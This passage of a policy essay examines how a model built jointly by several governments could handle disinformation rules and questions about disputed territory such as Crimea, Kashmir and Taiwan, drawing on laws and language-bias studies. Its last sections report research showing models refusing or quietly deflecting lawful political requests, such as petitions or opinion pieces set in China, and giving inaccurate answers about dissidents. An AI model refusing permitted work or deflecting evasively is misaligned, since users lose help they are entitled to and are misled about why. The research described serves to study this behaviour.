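The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 neither bans nor defines disinformation, as Privacy-Web's Dutch article *Van belofte naar beleid* points out. The act makes online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU assess and reduce the risks they create for elections, public debate, security and health. According to the preamble (Council of the European Union, 2022), these companies should consider misleading content even when it is legal, and member states needn't have their regulators rule on particular items. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for managing the risks badly, but the company decides what to do about each post.

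In a 2020 action plan, the European Commission distinguished disinformation, which people spread to deceive or for gain, from misinformation, which they share without meaning harm. The Code of Conduct on Disinformation (*The Code*), a voluntary code for companies that has been part of the Digital Services Act's framework since July 2025, drops the distinction. It uses "Disinformation" for both, as well as for influence operations and foreign interference. EDMO's *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024), a report from an EU-backed network of fact-checkers and researchers, found that platforms were also unwilling to consider intent in their own policies. Bentzen points out in *Online information manipulation and information integrity* (2024) that it is hard to tell whether someone means to deceive, which gives platforms a practical reason to leave intent out. AI developers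 have the same difficulty, because a request for an essay seldom shows whether the user believes its claims.

The EU has been much blunter about certain speakers. In March 2022 it banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from broadcasting in the bloc, regardless of what their programs contained.

### The American objection

American courts punish particular lies, such as fraud, perjury and defamation. But in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won a military medal, and most of the justices rejected the idea that a statement loses constitutional protection just because it is false.

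President Trump signed an order on federal censorship on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (2025), accuses the Biden administration of having "trampled free speech rights" by censoring Americans online. Its main complaint, according to Tech Policy Press' *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (2025), is that officials pressured social media companies to suppress speech the government disliked. The order tells the attorney general to investigate. WBHM's *A White House order claims to end ‘censorship.’ What does that mean?* quotes a promise that the government will no longer "label the speech of our own citizens as misinformation", which treats the government's use of the label as a harm in itself.

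The administration soon applied the same view to Europe. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners who censor Americans, and in December the State Department used them against five Europeans. They included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and Clare Melford, head of the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for advertisers and has signed the EU code. Rubio said the five had led efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing American opinions. European leaders replied that the EU makes its own laws and that Washington was trying to intimidate it.

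Rubio's charge is partly fair. A company that could lose 6% of its turnover has a reason to remove doubtful posts, even though the act doesn't order platforms to remove any lawful ones. But Breton and Melford were taking part in a system that an elected parliament had approved.

Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and not favor "ideological dogmas", of which the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Companies can still sell other models to everyone else. But the order requires somebody in the buying agency to judge whether a model's answers are true and neutral, which is close to the role that the January order condemned. A supporter could reply that any customer may specify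 what it buys. Under MacAskill's plan, though, the United States could pass minor decisions alone, and might apply its purchasing standard to everyone.

Some of the other founders side with neither the EU nor the United States. Britain has made it a crime to knowingly send a false message with the intent to cause real psychological or physical harm. Australia's government dropped a bill on online misinformation in November 2024 because it lacked the votes in the Senate. South Korea's legislature passed a law in December 2025 that lets courts award up to five times the damage that fabricated reports cause, and the US State Department also objected to this law.

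### A summary of civilian deaths

Suppose a missile hits a market during a war. The local hospital says 42 civilians died, and UN monitors have confirmed 31 of the names. The government that fired the missile says the missile hit an ammunition store and killed no civilians. If a user asks a model to summarize the reports, a careful answer would give both figures and the denial, each with its source.

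If the missile was Russian, this answer could be a crime in Russia, even though it attributes every claim. Meduza's *Holding people liable for stating the facts* (2022) describes a Russian teenager, Alexey, who reposted a message about the killing of nuclear safety staff. The message named its source, the Ukrainian presidential adviser Mykhailo Podolyak, but a month later investigators accused Alexey of spreading knowingly false information. A model that followed Russian law would give only the Defense Ministry's account, or just refer the user to the ministry's website. If another country had fired the missile, Article 207.3 wouldn't apply and the model could give the careful answer.

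In Singapore the model could give the careful answer straight away. The act covers anything that even one user in Singapore can see over the internet, so a chatbot's reply probably counts, although parliament passed the act before chatbots were common. If a minister decided that the figure of 42 was false, the developer might have to attach a correction to that answer and to similar ones. The act counts friendly relations with other countries as part of the public interest, so the minister could step in on behalf of a foreign government. In a more serious case, the minister could order the developer to stop communicating the claim, and the model would then have to refuse.

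A model could also give the careful answer under EU law, and no European official would have to rule on the number of deaths. If regulators treated the chatbot as a very large search engine, its developer would have to consider whether its answers about the war misled the public. Signatories of the EU code already do something similar, since their reports for late 2025 include chapters on the war in Ukraine, according to the European Commission. A developer might then give more weight to sources it considers reliable, which could reduce the denial to half a sentence. If only RT had carried the denial, a cautious developer might leave it out of the answer.

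American law would let the developer publish the careful answer or omit the deaths. When the customer is a federal agency, the order on government AI seems to require the careful answer, because the information is contradictory. But if the missile was American and the customer was the Pentagon, the department that denied the deaths would also judge whether the answer was truthful.

A project among democracies could probably approve the careful answer, since it is initially lawful in Singapore, the EU and the United States. The members would be more likely to disagree later, when one government wants a correction attached and another calls that censorship.

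### Is falsity simply a matter of fact?

The missile either killed 42 people at the market or it didn't, so an engineer might argue that the drafters can avoid politics by having the model refuse to write false statements, whoever dislikes the true ones. Whether they can use that rule depends on how much anyone knows when the request arrives.

The engineer's rule works best for settled facts. If a user wants a leaflet telling people to vote on Wednesday when the election is on Tuesday, the model can check the date, and no government is likely to defend the leaflet. But governments can agree that a statement is false and still disagree about whether the model should refuse to write it. German and American officials both know that the Holocaust happened, but Germany punishes people who publicly deny it, while the US Constitution protects them. A German delegate would probably want the model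 to refuse to write an essay denying the Holocaust. An American delegate who found the essay repellent might still object to a ban written by governments. More historical evidence wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because it is about harm and the powers of the state.

During a war, it may be impossible to verify a true report when it first appears. On August 29, 2021, an American drone struck a car in Kabul. America's top general called it a "righteous strike" against the Islamic State, while relatives said that it had killed a family. On September 17 the Pentagon admitted killing ten civilians, seven of them children. For those 19 days, a model that relied on the general would have treated an accurate report as false. Relying on relatives and local officials would have worked in Kabul but would fail elsewhere, because victims of an attack sometimes exaggerate their losses. The developers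 have to decide how much confirmation a report needs and whose confirmation counts, and governments' answers are likely to depend on whose army is accused.

Attribution avoids some of this problem. "The hospital reported 42 deaths" is true whatever happened at the market, so a model can write it without taking a position on the number. Attribution works better in a summary than in a eulogy, where few mourners would want to hear the person described as "allegedly killed".

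Forecasts are neither true nor false when people make them. In early 2022 American officials warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and Russian officials dismissed the warnings as hysteria and disinformation. If a user had asked a model that January for an article predicting the invasion, no fact-checker could have determined whether the prediction was true. A model banned from writing "false" predictions would have had to refuse whatever the labelers found implausible.

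Singapore's act seems not to cover pure predictions, because it applies only to what a reasonable person would take as a representation of fact. But many predictions come with factual claims. An article predicting that a bank will fail by Friday may say that the bank has already run out of cash, which the bank can disprove. A rule about falsity could cover the claim about the cash, but the prediction itself would need another rule, perhaps one against causing panic. Russia has a rule that would cover a forecast of military defeat. Interfax's *Putin signs bill instituting criminal liability for fake reports* reports that the law of March 2022 also bans public actions aimed at discrediting the use of the armed forces, an offence that doesn't require prosecutors to prove anything false.

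The engineer's rule might still be worth adopting for election dates and similar facts, but it leaves out most of the requests governments would disagree about.

### Rules about deceptive conduct

A rule can instead address how people spread a message, whether or not the message is true. Suppose a company that wants to build a dam asks a model for 200 comments, each to be posted under the name of a different invented local resident. Applying the rule doesn't require deciding whether the dam is a good idea. Even if everything the comments said about the dam was accurate, they would mislead readers about who was speaking and how many people supported it. A user could avoid the rule by requesting one comment at a time, but that is a detection problem, and governments have no particular reason to disagree about it.

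Experts cited in the United Nations report recommend focusing on the people behind a campaign and their behavior, partly because this protects free expression. EU policy has moved in the same direction, according to Bentzen. The EU code's list of manipulative conduct includes fake accounts, impersonation, malicious deepfakes, paid-for likes and the leaking of hacked documents. Singapore doubles the maximum prison term for spreading a falsehood if the offender uses a bot or a fake account to spread it faster. California requires disclosure when someone uses a bot to sell something or influence a vote. The EU, Singapore and California differ widely on false speech, so it is encouraging that all three object to disguised bots.

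Some of these rules still require a judgment about content. Singapore's ban on making bots covers only those that spread false statements. The last item on the EU code's list is artificially amplifying "disinformation", which is the disputed term itself. California's rule applies whether the bot's message is true or false, so it is a better starting point for drafters who want to avoid that dispute.

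Governments can also disagree about hiding one's identity online. The revised text of Singapore Statutes Online's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (2019) treats an account as inauthentic if the person who controls it isn't the person it claims as its holder and the claim is meant to mislead users. A dissident who invents a name and a life story to avoid arrest might fit this description. Signatories of the EU code, by contrast, affirm that they shouldn't prohibit pseudonyms. If someone asks a model to write a believable biography for a new account, it would be hard to tell whether the user is a dissident or a professional troll, because a troll can claim to be a dissident.

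Rules about conduct haven't prevented disputes between Washington and Brussels either. In May 2023 the two used the same term, "foreign information manipulation and interference", in a joint statement. In April 2025 US Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that tracked such campaigns, accusing it of having censored Americans. That December the European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, which had earlier left the EU's code of practice on disinformation. The Commission found that X had misled users by selling the blue check marks that once showed a verified identity, had kept a poor public record of its advertisements, and had obstructed researchers who wanted data. None of these violations concerned false posts. Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people and again complained of censorship.

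The reaction to the fine suggests that a rule about conduct can be as divisive as a rule about content when one government enforces it against another country's company. The reaction is weaker evidence about a joint project, because the United States would have voted for the rule and no member would be fining another member's companies.

Governments' own use of these methods is a more lasting difficulty. Russia's Doppelganger network has imitated the websites of Western news organizations. In 2024 Reuters reported that the American military had used fake social media accounts to discredit a Chinese Covid vaccine in the Philippines. Every member of a joint project could vote for a ban on fake accounts and still want an exception for its own intelligence services. It would have to ask for that exception in front of partners whose citizens might be targeted next.

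## Can a model answer questions about disputed territory without taking a side?

If someone asks which country Crimea is in, a model can say who claims the peninsula and who controls it. Most users will be satisfied with that answer, but some governments won't be, because it treats a question they consider settled as open.

Disputes over borders, unlike those over terrorism, extremism and disinformation, don't require anyone to allege harm. A schoolchild who asks which country Srinagar is in for a geography project has no harmful purpose, and the question doesn't clearly fit any category in a refusal policy organized around harms. Yet some states punish people for publishing maps that contradict their territorial claims.

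### Map laws in India and China

India's *Criminal Law Amendment Act, 1961* contains two relevant offenses. Anyone who questions the country's frontiers in a way likely to harm its safety or security risks up to three years in prison. Under a clause added in 1990, anyone who publishes a map of India that doesn't match those of the Survey of India, the national mapping agency, risks up to six months. The official map shows all of Jammu and Kashmir as Indian, including the parts that Pakistan and China hold.

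The government wanted the second offense because the first was hard to prove. Prosecutors had to show either a likely threat to security or bad faith, Home Minister Mufti Mohammad Sayeed explained in December 1989, according to a transcript from the upper house, the Rajya Sabha's *Criminal Law Amendment (Amending) Bill, 1989* (1989). The Rajya Sabha's *The Criminal Law Amendment (Amending) Bill, 1989* (1989) records the rest of the debate that evening. Ram Jethmalani, a lawyer who supported the bill, pointed out that it required no guilty intent, so an innocent mistake could be a crime. He trusted the government, which alone can start a case, not to prosecute frivolously. Another member, Sarojini Mahishi, complained that nobody had defined the map of India, since national institutes gave different figures for the country's territory.

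India also applies the map offense to software. According to The Siasat Daily's *Govt directs Google to remove Chinese app for showing wrong map*, India cited the law when it told Google to remove Ablo, a Chinese video chat app, from its app store. The app's map drew Jammu and Kashmir incorrectly and left out the Lakshadweep islands.

The national map regulations issued by China's State Council (*地图管理条例*, 2015) require citizens and organizations to use maps that show the country's territory correctly. Violators can face a fine of up to $31,000 or criminal charges, according to CityLab's *China Cracks Down on Politically Incorrect Maps* (2015). The Ministry of Natural Resources' map review rules (*地图审核管理规定*, 2006) require companies to get approval for most maps they publish, import or export, and for maps they intend to display only abroad.

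Chinese customs officers in Shandong province stopped 60,000 maps from leaving the country because they "mislabelled" Taiwan and omitted islands in the South China Sea, according to the BBC's *China seizes 60,000 maps over 'mislabelled' Taiwan*. A 2005 notice about online maps from China's State Bureau of Surveying and Mapping, *关于加强网上地图管理的通知*, objected that some websites colored Taiwan differently from the mainland, which could make readers think there were two countries.

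A text-only chatbot would probably not break India's map law, but current models can also draw maps. China's ban on AI content that undermines national unity covers text as well as maps.

### Different borders for different users

Companies that make online maps have dealt with these laws for years. Google's *When sources disagree* (2009) explains that the company consults treaties and bodies such as the UN, considers what local users expect, and includes all points of view "to the extent allowed by local law". Some laws forbid mentioning a dispute, so Google shows different borders in different countries.

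*MapWatch* (Soeller, Karahalios and colleagues, 2016) tracked how online maps show different borders to users in different countries. Every week, software downloaded Google's and Bing's maps as users in 250 countries and territories would see them, and the researchers paid workers to look for changed borders. They found seven places where the border depended on the viewer's location. On Google Maps, Russians saw a solid line between Crimea and the rest of Ukraine, Ukrainians saw no line, and everyone else saw a dashed one. China looked about 21% larger to users in China, mostly because of its claim to the South China Sea. Neither company's map had a notice that other versions existed.

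Google Maps showed Kashmir as fully Indian to people in India, but showed people elsewhere a dotted outline marking it as disputed, according to The Week's *Google Maps marks Kashmir's outlines as disputed when seen from outside India* (2020).

A developer could also make a chatbot's answers depend on the user's location. Google can adjust its Russian map without asking the Ukrainian or German government, but the members of a joint project would have to vote for a policy of telling users in Russia that Crimea is part of Russia. Germany, for one, would find that hard to explain at home.

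### What each side cites

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in early 2014 and annexed it after a referendum. On March 27, 2014, the UN General Assembly voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to declare the referendum invalid and ask international organizations not to recognize any change in Crimea's status. Ukraine cites this resolution, while Russia cites the referendum and the right of peoples to self-determination. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of state media, found that Russian outlets stress the 96–97% vote for "reunification" and call the peninsula's leader, Sergey Aksyonov, by his official title. Ukrainian outlets say he heads a "puppet government".

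Close allies don't always vote together on Ukraine's borders. In February 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against a UN General Assembly resolution that reaffirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity. The United States preferred its own short text, which didn't mention borders.

The dispute over Kashmir began in 1947, when British India split into India and Pakistan and the Hindu ruler of Jammu and Kashmir, a mostly Muslim state, signed a document joining it to India. India bases its claim on that document, while Pakistan cites UN Security Council Resolution 47 of 1948, which recommended a plebiscite. India answers that Pakistan was supposed to withdraw its fighters first and never did, and that in 1972 the two countries agreed to settle their differences between themselves. India, Pakistan and China each hold part of the territory today.

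Taiwan has had its own government, officially the Republic of China, since the Communists won the civil war on the mainland in 1949. In 1971 the UN General Assembly's Resolution 2758 recognized the People's Republic as the only legitimate representative of China at the UN and expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", Taiwan's ruler at the time. Beijing says the resolution settled that Taiwan belongs to China. Taipei and Washington point out that the text never mentions Taiwan and decides only who represents China at the UN.

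### Four possible answers and who objects

When a user asks which country a disputed place is in, a model can name one state, say who controls the place, report all the claims, or refuse to answer.

| Answer | Crimea | Srinagar, the largest city in Kashmir | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one state | Russia objects to "Ukraine"; Ukraine and most other governments object to "Russia" | Pakistan objects to "India"; India objects to "Pakistan" | Beijing objects to "Taiwan"; Taipei objects to "the People's Republic of China" |
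| Say who controls it | Ukraine objects unless the answer calls the control an occupation | Pakistan objects for the same reason; India objects to "controls" in place of "is in" | Beijing objects to calling the authorities in Taipei a government |
| Report all claims | Both object, since each considers the matter closed | India objects; Pakistan mostly welcomes it | Beijing objects; many Taiwanese dislike it too |
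| Refuse | Ukraine objects, since most UN members have given an answer | India objects | Taipei objects |

Reporting only who controls a place can be as provocative as naming the wrong owner, even though it sounds factual. On December 2, 2026, the Taiwanese airline EVA Air posted a video to celebrate its new flights to Delhi. The video's map left out the parts of Kashmir that Pakistan and China hold, so it showed roughly what India controls. Lalitha (2026), in *Taiwan airline under fire over wrong Kashmir map*, called the outline distorted and asked the airline to explain it. The airline didn't reply but took the video down the next evening.

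Reporting all the claims to Kashmir favors Pakistan. Pakistan's main point is that the territory's status is still open, and a model that calls it disputed has accepted that point. India says the ruler's signature settled the matter in 1947. On September 4, 2026, India voted for a UN resolution promoting world maps that show Africa and other regions at their true relative size. Two days later, its foreign ministry insisted that any such map depict Jammu and Kashmir and Ladakh as India's official map does, according to Outlook India's *UN-backed Proposed World Map Must Depict J-K, Ladakh* (2026).

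A disclaimer doesn't necessarily stop people from objecting to how a map shows disputed territory. In July 2026 a retired Bangladeshi diplomat showed a seminar in Dhaka a map with Jammu and Kashmir inside Pakistan. An Indian diplomat objected. He replied that the map was "for representational purposes only", and she repeated her objection, according to Prokerala's *'J&K integral part of India'* (2026).

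Usually the government that controls a territory wants its ownership treated as settled, and a rival claimant wants it treated as open. Japan takes both positions. It controls the Senkaku Islands, which China claims, and says no dispute over them exists. It also claims a pair of islets that South Korea controls, called Takeshima in Japanese and Dokdo in Korean, and says they are disputed, which South Korea denies. If a model reported all the claims in both cases, Japan would welcome its answer about the islets and object to its answer about the Senkakus.

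Japan and South Korea are both founders in MacAskill's plan, so the project would begin with a territorial dispute among its members. Some Korean developers already build their government's position into training material. *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness* (2026) describes a set of questions and answers on Korean culture. Graders had to reject any answer that departed from the South Korean foreign ministry's stance on Dokdo, the disputed islands, and were to apply this rule especially to answers in other languages.

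Refusing to answer can also offend people. In *Regarding DeepSeek AI Technology*, Padavi, an Indian member of parliament, told the lower house that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had confirmed that Uttar Pradesh and Andhra Pradesh are in India. When asked about Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims, it replied that the question was beyond its scope and suggested another subject. Padavi said this had hurt the feelings of tens of millions of Indians and called for a ban. He had some reason to read the refusal as an answer, because the model had answered when asked about the other two states.

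Windows 95 let users choose their time zone on a world map until India complained about the border it showed in Kashmir. Microsoft then removed all the maps from the operating system, as Soeller and colleagues recount. Removing them worked because nobody needs a map to set a clock, but a chatbot that refused every question about Kashmir would be of little use to the people who live there.

### BorderLines, an early test

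Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, tested whether a model assigns a disputed territory to the same country when asked in different languages. They took 251 territories from a Wikipedia list and wrote a multiple-choice question for each, such as whether Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast, is a territory of Spain or of Morocco. They asked each question in English and in the main language of every claimant, for a total of 726 questions in 49 languages.

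The researchers scored consistency as the percentage of language pairs in which a model gave the same answer to a question. If a model answers "Spain" in Spanish and English but "Morocco" in Arabic, only one of the three pairs matches, so the score is 33.

No model came close to 100. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, scored 65.6 on the 90 territories for which the list gave no single controlling state. Random guessing would have scored 43.5.

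For the other 161 territories, Li and colleagues also measured whether the language pulled the model toward the country that speaks it. They compared how often it named the controlling state when asked in that state's language (C) and in the other claimants' languages (N), and calculated

bias = (C − N) / N.

GPT-4 named the controlling state 76.9% of the time when asked in that state's language and 63.2% of the time when asked in the other languages, a relative bias of about 22%. The bias would be zero if the language didn't affect the answers.

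The researchers then tried to reduce the bias by having GPT-4 begin its answer with "As a UN peacekeeper". The bias fell to about 10%. When GPT-4 began its answer as a citizen of the country whose language it was using, the bias rose to about 34%.

GPT-4 was not reliably neutral in individual cases when answering as a peacekeeper. Without special instructions, it put Crimea in Russia when asked in Russian and in Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. As a peacekeeper, it said Ukraine both times. The peacekeeper role made matters worse on Taiwan. GPT-4 had named the Republic of China whether asked in the simplified characters used on the mainland or the traditional ones used in Taiwan, but as a peacekeeper it named the People's Republic when asked in simplified characters.

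The instructions told GPT-4 always to pick one country, so the test couldn't show whether it would have reported the competing claims if allowed to. Its answers suggest that it would have, since it added a note on Crimea's legal status in both Russian and Ukrainian. The Russian note mentioned only that other countries recognize the peninsula as Ukrainian, while the Ukrainian note called the annexation illegal.

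### Tests on newer models

Researchers still find that answers vary with language, though the latest models seem to change sides less often. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, asked models about disputes between the United States and China. They paired each proposition with its reverse so that a model that agreed with everything would score as neutral. All 11 models, including the American ones, leaned further toward China when asked in Mandarin. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025), which tested mostly small models, also found that answers on East Asian disputes changed with the language of the question.

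The largest recent test covers the war in Ukraine. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with 20 statements in 112 languages, ten times each. Half the statements favored Russia and half favored Ukraine. In one pair, the first statement was that Russia has a legitimate claim to Crimea because of its historical ties, and the second was that Ukraine has one because of its internationally recognized borders. The score is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, so −100 would mean complete agreement with Ukraine.

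The models' combined answers favored Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts. They scored −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Some of the variation may come from the translations, which software both produced and checked. Still, models tended to lean less toward Ukraine in the languages of countries with more favorable views of Russia, less support for Ukraine at the UN and, among donors, less aid to Ukraine. Chupilkin suspects that wartime propaganda has entered the training text but didn't trace any of it.

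In 2023, GPT-4's answer about which country Crimea belongs to depended on the language of the question. In 2026, the models tested favored Ukraine in every language, though more strongly in some than in others. The comparison is rough, because the 2023 test required a single country as the answer, while the 2026 test had models rate their agreement with statements about many aspects of the war. Still, it suggests that a Russian delegate to a joint project would now object to the model's answers in every language, including Russian.

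The best-known models do well on questions about Taiwan by Taipei's standard. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", in Chinese and English. GPT-5.2 passed all ten in both languages. Claude Opus 4.5 passed all ten in English and eight in Chinese. The Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max passed none in either language.

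Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and the scoring favors Taiwan's position. To pass, an answer must acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government. It fails if it is evasive or contains phrases such as "province of China". Taken literally, this rule would fail the true sentence "Beijing regards Taiwan as a province of China". Some answers that described the matter from the perspective of the People's Republic failed. The test therefore measures agreement with Taipei, and a Chinese official could build one with the opposite criteria that GPT-5.2 would fail.

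The evidence for differences between languages is also weaker than Ko suggests. The paper reports language bias in 15 of the 17 models, but its results list five that passed and failed the same questions in both languages. With only ten questions, the difference was statistically significant for just one model, DeepSeek Chat, which did worse in English.

None of these tests gives a model credit for reporting each side's claims fairly. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asks nine models "Who owns Crimea?", which also invites a one-word reply. A joint project that wanted its model to attribute claims to the side making them would have to write its own test.

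### Is attribution neutral enough?

A model can answer by attribution, in the form "X claims it, Y controls it". Defenders of this approach say that it is good enough for nearly everyone and that reference works have used it for decades. UN maps show a dotted line through Kashmir, with a note that the parties haven't agreed on its final status. A Russian and a Ukrainian official would both accept that Russia controls Crimea and that both countries claim it, whatever each thinks should follow. A schoolchild doing a geography project also learns more from that answer than from the name of one country.

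Reference works differ in how they show disputed territory. After Russia annexed Crimea, National Geographic marked the border and shaded the peninsula differently from both Russia and Ukraine, while Rand McNally followed the US State Department and kept showing it as part of Ukraine, according to Boise State Public Radio (2014). Soeller and colleagues argue that deciding to show uncertainty is itself a value judgment that the countries involved may reject. According to Google's *Understand country borders and names*, the company uses the same gray dashes for disputed borders and for provisional ones that all the states involved observe, so the dashes alone don't show whether a border is disputed.

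A policy of attributing claims also needs a rule about which claims to mention. If one government's claim is enough, any state can turn its neighbor's land into "disputed territory" by claiming it. India has governed Arunachal Pradesh since independence and holds elections there, and many Indians would resent a model that mentioned China's claim whenever someone asked about the state. In 2022 Russia announced the annexation of four more Ukrainian regions, including areas its army didn't hold.

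The model could add how many countries recognize each claim. This works well for Crimea, since few governments accept the annexation. It works badly for Taiwan, which only about a dozen states recognize diplomatically even though it has had its own government, army and currency for over 75 years. There isn't much to count for Kashmir, because many governments avoid saying whose it is. The drafters might have to negotiate a separate formula for each dispute.

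The developers of a jointly built model would also have to agree on verbs. Ukraine says Russia "occupies" Crimea. "Administers" suggests routine government, and "controls" omits how the control began. The model can attribute "occupies" to Ukraine, but it still needs a verb for its own descriptions.

These difficulties are real but smaller than those over terrorism. Most of the founding members MacAskill proposes already describe Crimea and Kashmir in roughly this way, and Japan and South Korea could probably accept an answer that gave both names for the islets. China would be the hard case. MacAskill left Taiwan out of the founding group so that China might join, but if it did, its delegates would have to approve a description of Taiwan that would be illegal on a Chinese map.

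Some tasks also leave no room for a sentence attributing each claim to the government that makes it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a test of how many facts models know, takes its answers from Wikidata, a public database that gives one country per place. Wikidata listed a cape in Crimea under Ukraine, and a cay in the Spratly Islands, which China, Vietnam and the Philippines all claim, under Vietnam. The researchers dropped the question about the cay. A model working as an agent can't always skip such a question. If a user asks it to send a parcel to Simferopol, the Crimean capital, and the order form has a menu of countries, the model has to choose Russia or Ukraine or leave the parcel unsent.

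## Do models built in different countries refuse different things?

Chinese and American models refuse different things, most clearly on requests about politics in China. But American models also refuse more often when a request names China. On several other subjects, two models from the same country can differ more than the two countries' averages do.

Researchers have mostly compared American and Chinese models, since those two countries produce most of the leading ones. They have tested a few European and Russian models and hardly any from Britain, Canada or Japan. The evidence is therefore more relevant to a joint project that includes China than to one limited to MacAskill's nine founders.

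### Questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects whose Chinese Wikipedia pages the government had blocked. They asked nearly every model the questions in 100 separate conversations, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

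In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Models refused somewhat less in English, but the language made much less difference than the country the model came from.

Pan and Xu counted a refusal when a short answer contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This misses answers that withhold facts in other ways. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist who contributed to nuclear weapons technology. An answer about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and said the government manages the internet according to law. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers in Chinese were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for OpenAI's models. Some of these errors may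 be ordinary mistakes, which models make most often on obscure subjects.

Thirty of the questions were less sensitive, and on those the Chinese and American models refused at much more similar rates. This suggests that the Chinese models were not simply less capable or more cautious about everything. It can still be hard to predict what will seem sensitive. For example, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

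Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so most of these percentages are out of date. The two from 2025 still differed widely, with DeepSeek refusing 36% of the time and GPT-4o never. Pan and Xu also tested the models through programming interfaces (APIs), and consumer apps can be stricter. Ernie Bot's app, for example, sometimes ended a conversation and erased it from the user's history.

### The same request in two places

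Pan and Xu couldn't tell how the same models would treat the same request about another country, because a question about a Chinese dissident has no exact equivalent in France. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* by changing only the names of the cities and the government. In one request, a citizen wants help with a lawful, peaceful activity concerning a pension reform. The cities are Chengdu and Xi'an in one version, Paris and Toulouse in another, and Ashford and Northgate, which are meant to be fictional, in a third.

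The researchers wrote 216 such requests on 18 policy topics. Half supported the government and the other half opposed it. Half asked for help organizing other people, for example in a petition or a one-day strike, and the other half asked for help writing an opinion piece as an individual. The researchers sent the requests in English to four Chinese models, four American ones, and two small models whose weights anyone can download, one from each country.

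| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set in a foreign democracy | Refused when set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small downloadable models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese model Kimi gave a user a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When researchers substituted Chinese cities, it withheld the plan and directed the user to official channels.

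The Chinese models refused about as often for fictional places as for foreign ones, so place names in general don't explain the difference. Doubao raises the Chinese average for foreign democracies considerably because it refused 61% of those requests, while the other three Chinese models refused 11% to 13%. All four refused most of the requests about China.

The Chinese models also refused 59.7% of the requests to organize people but only 32.6% of the requests to write something alone. Even when the user wanted to support the government, they refused 53.7% of the organizing requests and 23.6% of the solo writing requests. Organizing made little difference for nonpolitical events such as a charity book drive.

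This resembles what political scientists have found about censorship on Chinese social media. Censors have left much criticism of the government online but removed posts that could bring crowds together, whether they supported or opposed the government. A government can learn from complaints, but even a friendly crowd is dangerous because it could later turn against the government.

The models' refusals don't match this distinction exactly. They refused 42% of the requests for help with a critical opinion piece, which involves no organizing. To check whether the models had misclassified those requests, the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them. Three of the four correctly classified 95% of the solo critical pieces as not involving organizing. Doubao refused even to classify most of the requests about organizing in China. The models also differ from one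 another, since organizing raised Doubao's refusal rate by 49 percentage points and didn't raise DeepSeek's. If Chinese rules are behind the pattern, the companies seem to have applied them differently.

When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, the effect of organizing stayed almost the same, but the gap between China and foreign democracies shrank from about 62 points to 18.4. One reason is that the models deflected more often, meaning they sent the user to official channels, hedged heavily or otherwise avoided the task without openly refusing. They did this in 23% of their answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Counting these answers as failures to help widens the gap to 32.3 points, although some of them did give partial help. Deflection accounts for roughly a third of the shrinkage, and the rest has no clear explanation.

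A member state that checked a joint model's compliance by counting open refusals could overestimate how helpful these models were in Chinese.

Two AI systems did most of the grading for this study. People who regraded a sample of 480 answers found a similar gap, 77.3% for China and 21.6% for foreign countries. A larger limitation is that the foreign cities were all in democracies, so the experiment can't show whether the Chinese models refuse more often about China because it is their developers' home or would refuse as often about Saudi Arabia.

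Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, found signs that the developer's home country matters elsewhere too. They asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia to describe 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the UN. The models refused only 3.3% of the time overall. But Russian models refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia, while Google's Gemini, with its default filters on, refused most often about people born in the United States. American law doesn't forbid describing American politicians, so a company can apparently have its own reasons to avoid politics at home, such as fear of being accused of bias.

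### Subjects on which origin predicts little

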